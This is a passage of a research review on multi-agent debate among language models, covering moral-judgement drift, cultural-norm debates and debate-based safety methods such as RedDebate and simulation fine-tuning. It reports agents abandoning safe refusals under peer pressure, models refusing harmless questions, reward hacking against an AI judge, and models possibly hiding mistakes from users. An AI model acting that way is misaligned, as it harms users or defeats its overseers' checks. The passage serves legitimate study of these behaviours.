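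One discussion in the paper shows how far this can go. The agents consider a wartime dilemma in which an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children unless the parent hands over one of them. The first agent rates handing over a child at 2, and the second at 3. Each then praises the other's nuance and raises its rating a little. By the last round both are at 6, and the first agent's private rating is 7. The later messages mostly repeat earlier ones, adding vague ideas such as "moral resilience". Conformity alone would have left the ratings between 2 and 3, but each agent seems to have treated the other's small increase as a reason to raise its own rating again.

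This is a single example, and the experiment doesn't show that hearing another agent caused the shift. The group prompt differed from the solo one, and a solo model answered once instead of reconsidering over six rounds. Gemini's behaviour on Reddit posts shows how much a prompt alone can change a model's responses. A control could have one agent reread and revise its own answer six times. If its ratings also climbed, repeated reconsideration would explain the shift, rather than the group.

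Human groups also become more utilitarian when they discuss such dilemmas. But according to research that Keshmirian and colleagues cite, human groups shift because they pay more attention to consequences, while the reasons varied between models. GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when breaking it did more good. Llama 3.3 groups also became more favourable to some actions with the worst outcomes, which no utilitarian would endorse. Five of the six models became more accepting of harming someone as a means to an end. Keshmirian and colleagues also report that groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but most of the figures in their table have the opposite sign, so that claim is hard to rely on.

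Whether the shift is an improvement depends on one's moral theory. A utilitarian might welcome some of it, while a doctor who has promised to do no harm might not. In practice, designers can't tell from testing one copy of a model how several copies will judge after a discussion.

### When someone supplies the standard

Models debating a moral question have an easier task when the prompt specifies which norm applies. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) used about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. Each story comes with a country and a rule of thumb, and the model must say whether the behaviour follows the rule, breaks it or does neither. These questions have an answer key because people have already decided which norm applies.

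Seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters debated in all 21 possible pairs. Each model answered, commented on the other's answer and answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma 2 27B, read the exchange and decided. In a second version, an agent could choose to reflect on its own answer instead of commenting on the other's. The table gives average accuracy in per cent and parity. Parity is a cultural group's accuracy divided by accuracy on stories from English-speaking countries, averaged over eight groups. A parity of 1 would mean equal accuracy.

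| Method | Accuracy | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| One small model, no rule given | 48.6 | 0.905 |
| One small model, rule given | 66.9 | 0.960 |
| The same, with self-reflection | 68.9 | 0.969 |
| Debate | 76.3 | 0.972 |
| Debate with optional self-reflection | 75.6 | 0.958 |
| The larger model alone, rule given | 79.2 | 0.964 |

Stating the rule improved both accuracy and parity more than debate did. It raised a single small model's accuracy by 18 points and closed more than half of the gap between cultures. Debate then raised accuracy by another nine points, but about half of that came from the larger model's decisions. Before those decisions were counted, the debaters averaged about 72%, five points above a small model alone and three above self-reflection. That gain is evidence that the exchange itself helped.

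Ki and colleagues emphasise that debate lets small models perform comparably to the larger one. In the plain version, only two of the 21 pairs matched the larger model, and it helped them settle disagreements. On average, the larger model did better by answering alone. They also report that the share of stories on which both debaters were right rose from 29.5% to 63.7% during the debate. Two models that are each right about 67% of the time must both be right on at least a third of the stories, so a starting figure of 29.5% means that the opening answers in these debates were worse than the models' usual answers. Part of the rise is therefore a return to their usual accuracy.

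The parity results are encouraging but modest. Debate averaged 0.972, barely above self-reflection's 0.969, and there are only 30 to 40 stories per country. The best pair in plain debate, Gemma 2 and Aya 23, reached 0.994, though the best of 21 pairs will score high partly by luck.

The task is also closer to applying a written rule than to making a moral judgement. That may be what a company needs if it has already chosen its norms, but it doesn't help with the Disneyland dispute, where people disagree about which norm should decide the case.

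### Whose view does the group adopt?

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares models' judgements with people's on contested cases. It uses 131 relationship disputes from an older collection of Reddit posts, all with human judgements that averaged 3 on a scale from 1 (the post's author is to blame) to 5 (the others are). Four models judged the disputes, with and without personas that specified age, gender, country, class, politics and personality. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick blamed the post's author more than people did, whichever persona they had. Qwen3-235B more often blamed the others.

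That is nearly the reverse of GPT-4.1's tendency to side with the author, so models don't share one fixed bias on such disputes. Small changes to the prompt also shifted the results. GPT-4o averaged 2.72 when judging from outside, 3.30 when told to imagine being the author, and 1.82 when told to imagine being the opponent. Llama 4 Maverick moved from 2.71 to 3.05 when the two options swapped places, which removed its apparent bias.

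Pairs of personas that had disagreed then debated for up to five rounds. Personas with libertarian politics or an open, agreeable personality reached consensus more often, and authoritarian ones less often. The agents' confidence, measured by the probability they gave their chosen rating, rose during the debates whether or not they had changed their minds, so rising confidence does not show that a debate has found a better answer.

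Unlike Sachdeva and van Nuenen, Liu and colleagues found that speaking order made no significant difference to consensus or confidence. The two results are compatible because Liu and colleagues' agents had all given a rating before the debate, so even the second speaker had a position to defend. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's round-robin Reddit debates, the second speaker formed its first verdict after reading another agent's. If that explains the difference, asking every agent for a private verdict first would remove much of the order effect, but it would also give more influence to models that rarely change their verdicts.

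Debate often moves models closer to agreement, but the position they reach depends on the debate's design. In synchronous debates between different models, the group tends to adopt the view of the model that changes its answers least. In round-robin debates, the first speaker can matter more, and copies of one model may all move to a position that none of them held at the start. On contested questions, none of these experiments shows that debate brings models closer to what people think.

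Agreement between models from different companies is also weak evidence that people would agree with them. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared the principles that models and people chose to justify their moral judgements. Frontier models resembled one another more than they resembled the human annotators, and often gave different grounds for the same judgement. Overlap with people was lowest for principles about duties, at 0.235 on the same kind of similarity scale.

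Newer studies have designs that could separate these influences. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) compares a group's verdict with the answer the underlying model gives alone, to measure how much the discussion changed. It also uses 100 Reddit disputes, each judged almost unanimously by more than 45 people, and those judgements serve as an approximate answer key. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) puts one agent among three others and varies how many support its view, from all three to none. It tests models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 78 dilemmas, 56 of which have about 300 human responses each.

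With that many human responses, researchers could also run a fairer test on questions where people are divided. They could repeat the same debate many times in shuffled orders and compare the spread of its verdicts with the spread of human opinion. If 60% of people blamed the boyfriend, a group of models that blamed him every time would match the majority but lose the minority's view.

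## Does debate make responses safer, and can a model keep the gain?

Unlike the Reddit disputes, a request for help with stealing passwords usually has an agreed answer, so it is easier to tell whether a debate improved the reply. In *RedDebate*, Asad and colleagues had models debate such requests and stored lessons from the debates for later use. They used two groups of three small models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5-mini in the first, and Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B and an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in the second. The prompts came from HarmBench, where requests for harmful help are direct, and CoSafe, where they are hidden in a conversation.

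One debate begins with a request for a way to extract password hashes from a database. The first agent explains a method and calls it educational, the second declines in a single sentence, and the third describes how to protect a database from the attack. After reading these replies, the first agent switches to prevention, and the second writes a fuller answer that also covers prevention.

Each debate lasts three rounds. Afterwards LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labels every reply. If any reply is unsafe, GPT-4o-mini writes a short lesson about what went wrong, and the system saves it for later debates. LlamaGuard can't influence a debate that runs without these lessons, so researchers can use those debates to measure the effect of the exchange alone.

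### What the exchange contributes

The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies without any memory. In one version of the debate, a single debater faces one agent that always supports its reply and another that always attacks it. In another, GPT-4o-mini questions the debaters about their reasoning.

| Method | HarmBench, group 1 | HarmBench, group 2 | CoSafe, group 1 | CoSafe, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
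| One reply | 38.7 | 44.4 | 7.4 | 8.1 |
| Each agent revises alone | 32.9 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 7.9 |
| Ordinary debate | 28.8 | 34.7 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Supporter and attacker | 24.9 | 36.4 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Debate with a questioner | 21.0 | 28.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 |

Asad and colleagues report that debate alone cut unsafe replies on HarmBench by up to 17.7 points, from 38.7% to 21.0%. But 5.8 of those points came from agents rereading and revising only their own replies. Reading one another's replies added 4.1 points, and the questioner added the other 7.8. In the second group, the same three steps cut unsafe replies by 7.4, 2.3 and 5.8 points. Reading one another's replies, the step closest to GVIC, contributed least in both groups.

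(These percentages average over all three rounds, including the first, when no agent has read another's reply. The last replies of a debate should therefore be safer than the table suggests.)

Mistral, the least safe of the three models in the first group, also accounted for most of the benefit of reading others' replies. Its replies were unsafe 48.5% of the time when it revised alone and 37.2% of the time in debate. Llama did slightly worse in debate, at 21.3% compared with 19.1% alone. Some agents that began with a safe refusal later gave a harmful reply, and in one printed example this happened after both of the other agents had given one. So agents seem to abandon safe refusals much as they abandon correct answers to factual questions, at least in small models. Asad and colleagues suggest that pressure to take part leads agents to give unsafe replies. A version of Llama without instruction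 training got worse overall, from 33.8% unsafe in the first round to 38.8% in the third.

The questioner, GPT-4o-mini, is more capable than the debaters and may have steered them towards safer replies, which makes its contribution harder to interpret. With a 3B Llama model as the questioner, unsafe replies still fell over three rounds, from 34.2% to 9.4% for Gemma and from 41.6% to 14.9% for Qwen. The R1 model's rate fell only from 66.8% to 57.9%. It also started far above its 44.8% in the main experiment, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

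When each model in the second group wrote five replies independently, 42.7% of them were unsafe. This was almost the same as with three replies, as expected, since writing more replies doesn't make the average one safer. But all five were unsafe on only 29.7% of prompts, so a filter that always found a safe reply when there was one would have done about as well as the debate with a questioner, at 28.9%. No real filter is that reliable, but the system already runs LlamaGuard and could use it to choose a reply.

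Larger models also improved. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro started with low unsafe rates, and three rounds of ordinary debate cut them to 0.5% and 1.3%. The rate for the full DeepSeek-R1 fell from 28.3% to 2.5%. Some of the improvement probably came from revision alone, as it did with the small models.

### What the lessons and guardrails contribute

The system can store its lessons as text and add the five most relevant ones to an agent's prompt. It can also train them into the model by adjusting a small set of added weights, about 0.1% of the total, after every ten new lessons, or it can combine the two methods. Alternatively, GPT-4o can turn the lessons into guardrails, which are rules that detect and reject a type of harmful request before the agent answers.

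The next table gives the percentage of unsafe replies on HarmBench in debates with a questioner. The last row is for a method without debate, in which each model criticises and revises its own replies using human-written rules.

| Method | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 21.0 | 28.9 |
| Lessons as text | 15.2 | 6.4 |
| Lessons in the weights | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| Both | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| Guardrails | 3.6 | 0.2 |
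| Self-critique with written rules | 15.4 | 8.3 |

Self-critique beat debate without memory in both groups, by 20 points in the second. On these direct requests, reading written rules about what counts as unsafe apparently helps a model more than reading other models' replies. On CoSafe, though, self-critique left more unsafe replies than answering once without revision.

A separate test on HarmBench, using ordinary debate, isolates the effects of the text lessons and the exchange more cleanly. In a one-round debate, no agent reads another's reply. Without lessons, 36.8% of these replies were unsafe, compared with 16.5% with lessons. After three rounds, the shares were 28.9% without lessons and 11.7% with them. The lessons alone therefore cut unsafe replies by 20 points, and the exchange alone cut them by 8. Debating beyond three rounds didn't help agents that had lessons. After five rounds,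 18.4% of their replies were unsafe, slightly more than with no exchange.

Debate could still be useful as a source of lessons, because it reveals failures that a first reply doesn't. Asad and colleagues tested this indirectly by ending a debate as soon as every reply in a round was safe. This removed 46% of the replies, along with any failures that would have appeared later. Lessons from the shorter debates left 17.8% of replies unsafe, compared with 16.0% for lessons from the full ones, so the later rounds helped only a little. The test doesn't show whether lessons drawn from one model's mistakes, without debate, would have worked equally well.

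The guardrail results are much weaker evidence about debate than they appear. A guardrail rejects the request, so a low score mostly reflects the filter rather than how the agents would have replied. The rules also came from debates on HarmBench, the same benchmark used to test them. The scores leave out replies with technical errors, which made up 25% of Phi's replies on HarmBench and 13% to 22% of those from the second group. LlamaGuard agreed with human labels on 87% of 315 replies, so it isn't accurate enough to establish that only 0.2% of replies are unsafe.

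Better evidence comes from prompts that weren't used to create the lessons, which Qwen answered once, without debate. On WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past a model's training, text lessons from HarmBench cut Qwen's rate of unsafe replies from 41.5% to 6.5%. On Aegis-2, which covers a wider range of hazards, the rate fell from 6.2% to 1.2%. The lessons appear to generalise, and they work when no other agent is present.

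### The cost in refusals

Asad and colleagues checked whether the lessons made models too cautious. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions, models with memory refused at most 1.8%. XSTest is a harder check because its safe questions look dangerous. The table gives the percentage of these questions that each model in the first group answered without refusing.

| Memory | Mistral | Llama | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
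| None | 73.6 | 82.4 | 80.8 |
| Lessons as text | 72.8 | 83.2 | 80.8 |
| Lessons in the weights | 74.0 | 91.6 | 80.8 |
| Both | 59.6 | 85.6 | 72.8 |
| Guardrails | 80.6 | 91.2 | 80.5 |

Text lessons alone barely reduced how often models answered harmless questions. Combining them with trained weights made Mistral and Phi much safer on HarmBench, but lowered their rate of answering harmless questions by 14 and 8 points. The guardrail figures are odd because they show models answering more requests after adding a filter that can only reject them. The software around the filter may have changed the prompts, or failed runs may have been left out of the count.

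These tests gave memory to individual models, so they don't measure whether an exchange between agents leads to needless refusals, which is the concern with GVIC's cautious agents.

### Three routes to a lasting change

The simplest way to keep what a debate produced is to store its lessons as text. People can read the lessons, correct them and give them to another model. But the underlying model doesn't change, so without the lessons it responds as it did before. Someone could also try to corrupt the stored lessons by provoking debates that produce misleading ones. Asad and colleagues acknowledge this risk but didn't test it.

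Another method turns the result of a debate into preference labels. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise. A program finds the majority among the final answers and sorts the responses by whether they match it. Training then makes matching responses more likely. This suits questions with short answers that a program can compare. Free-text replies to the crocodile enthusiast would have no majority. The agents could choose between two finished replies instead, but Li and colleagues found that such choices often differ from people's.

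The most direct way to keep the gain is to train the model on the improved replies. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*. A model first answers a request, then imagines up to four roles that the answer would affect and plays all of them. One role carries out the advice step by step while the others react. The same model acts as a moderator, which rejects implausible actions, notes possible harm and decides which roles learn about each event. Finally, the model summarises the consequences, criticises its first answer and rewrites it. Like debate, this method improves a reply by bringing in several points of view, but it isn't debate in the sense used here because the roles don't answer the user's question.

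Pang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on rewritten answers and on dialogues from the simulations, using 6,000 helpful and 6,000 harmful requests. They started from the uncensored Wizard-Vicuna models that Zou and colleagues later used. The table shows the fine-tuned 30B model's net win rates over the original model, in per cent, as judged by GPT-4.

| Version | HH-RLHF | SAFE-RLHF | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
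|---|---|---|---|---|
| With simulation | 74 | 88 | 78 | 75 |
| Fine-tuned, answering directly | 78 | 69 | 82 | 73 |

The fine-tuned model kept nearly all of the gain without running a simulation. The improvement also carried over to other collections of harmful requests, even though the training requests came only from HH-RLHF.

The size of the improvement is less certain because Pang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider helpfulness and level of detail as well as harmlessness, and fine-tuning made the answers more detailed. When GPT-4 judged harmlessness alone, the fine-tuned model's lead over four other training methods on HH-RLHF shrank by 12 to 15 points but was still at least 30 points. Volunteers also preferred the fine-tuned 13B model to GPT-4 on SAFE-RLHF.

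Asad and colleagues trained models on the text of lessons, with less consistent results. In debates with a questioner, Qwen's unsafe replies on HarmBench fell from 28.6% to 2.6%, but the R1 model's fell only from 33.4% to 30.1%, and Phi's stayed at 21.6%. A lesson describes a mistake without demonstrating a better reply, and some models may be unable to work out one from the description.

Newer work trains models on disagreements about values. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on negotiations between two copies of a model with conflicting personas to align the model to a group's values.

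### What a biased group or a cautious judge would teach

Training on majority labels is risky when the debaters share a bias, because a mistake that would otherwise spoil one reply can carry over into later debates. Suppose every agent treats a question about permits for exotic reptiles as a sign of smuggling. They all refuse, the program marks refusal as the preferred response, and training makes the agents even more likely to refuse in the next debate.

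The role-playing method has a similar limit. Pang and colleagues say that it draws on social norms the model already contains and doesn't create new knowledge. Results from a test of social stereotypes fit that description. Fine-tuning raised the 7B model's accuracy from 34% to 48% on questions about age, from 44% to 50% on race, and from 42% to 46% on gender. The model evidently had some unused knowledge, but it still got at least half of the questions in each category wrong.

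A judge that rewards caution causes a different problem. In Asad and colleagues' system, only unsafe replies lead to new lessons, so no lesson ever corrects a needless refusal. They also tried GPT-OSS-20B, a heavily safeguarded model, as a debater. Its unsafe share on HarmBench was about 1%, the lowest in its group, because it nearly always declined in a few words and ignored the other agents. This measure does not distinguish such refusals from careful, useful replies.

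When Pang and colleagues trained the model only on data from harmful requests, its score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability, fell from 6.99 to 6.50. The model also became bad at running the simulation that had made its training data good. Before training, answers revised through simulation won 92% of comparisons with the original model's answers, excluding ties. Afterwards, they won 21%. Adding helpful examples to the training data raised this to 63%, and adding the simulated dialogues raised it to 96%.

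A trained model may also learn to score well with the judge without becoming safer, which is a form of reward hacking. LlamaGuard determines which replies produce lessons and also scores the results, so some of the measured gain could come from reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) presents debate as a partial remedy when the training signal comes from an AI judge, but lists making judges harder to exploit as future work.

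### Paying once or paying every time

Debating every request is slow. Pang and colleagues timed their method on Mistral 7B and found that an average answer took 3.5 seconds from the original model, 342 seconds with simulation and 6 seconds after fine-tuning. If all 12,000 training requests had to go through the simulator at that speed, one machine would need about 47 days. The fine-tuned model would then save 336 seconds per answer, making up that time after about 12,200 requests, plus more to cover the training run. As a rough rule, fine-tuning saves time overall once a company expects to answer more requests than it needs as training examples, and a popular chatbot passes that point very quickly.

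Text lessons take even less compute because they need no training run. A three-agent debate over three rounds takes nine replies, while a model with stored lessons can answer in one. In the HarmBench test above, one round with lessons also produced safer responses than three rounds without them.

Running a debate each time makes more sense for rare, serious requests, or when the designers can't train the model. It also avoids repeating the training whenever a new model replaces the old one.

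### Are safer replies evidence of changed dispositions?

Safer replies during a debate provide little evidence of how a model behaves alone, because they depend on what the other agents wrote. The same is true of replies that depend on text lessons or guardrails.

By contrast, the fine-tuned model of Pang and colleagues gave better answers without any simulation, even on requests from collections it hadn't trained on. This is a real but narrow change in how it tends to respond to harmful requests. Most of the test questions are easy to recognise as harmful, and a model could learn to handle those well while still flattering users, or misleading them when it has something to gain.

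Research on training through debate hasn't closed this gap. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026) says future work should connect debate to scheming, sycophancy and deception, as well as to judges' scores. Measuring these behaviours would require situations unlike the training requests, such as a long task in which the model could hide a mistake from its user.
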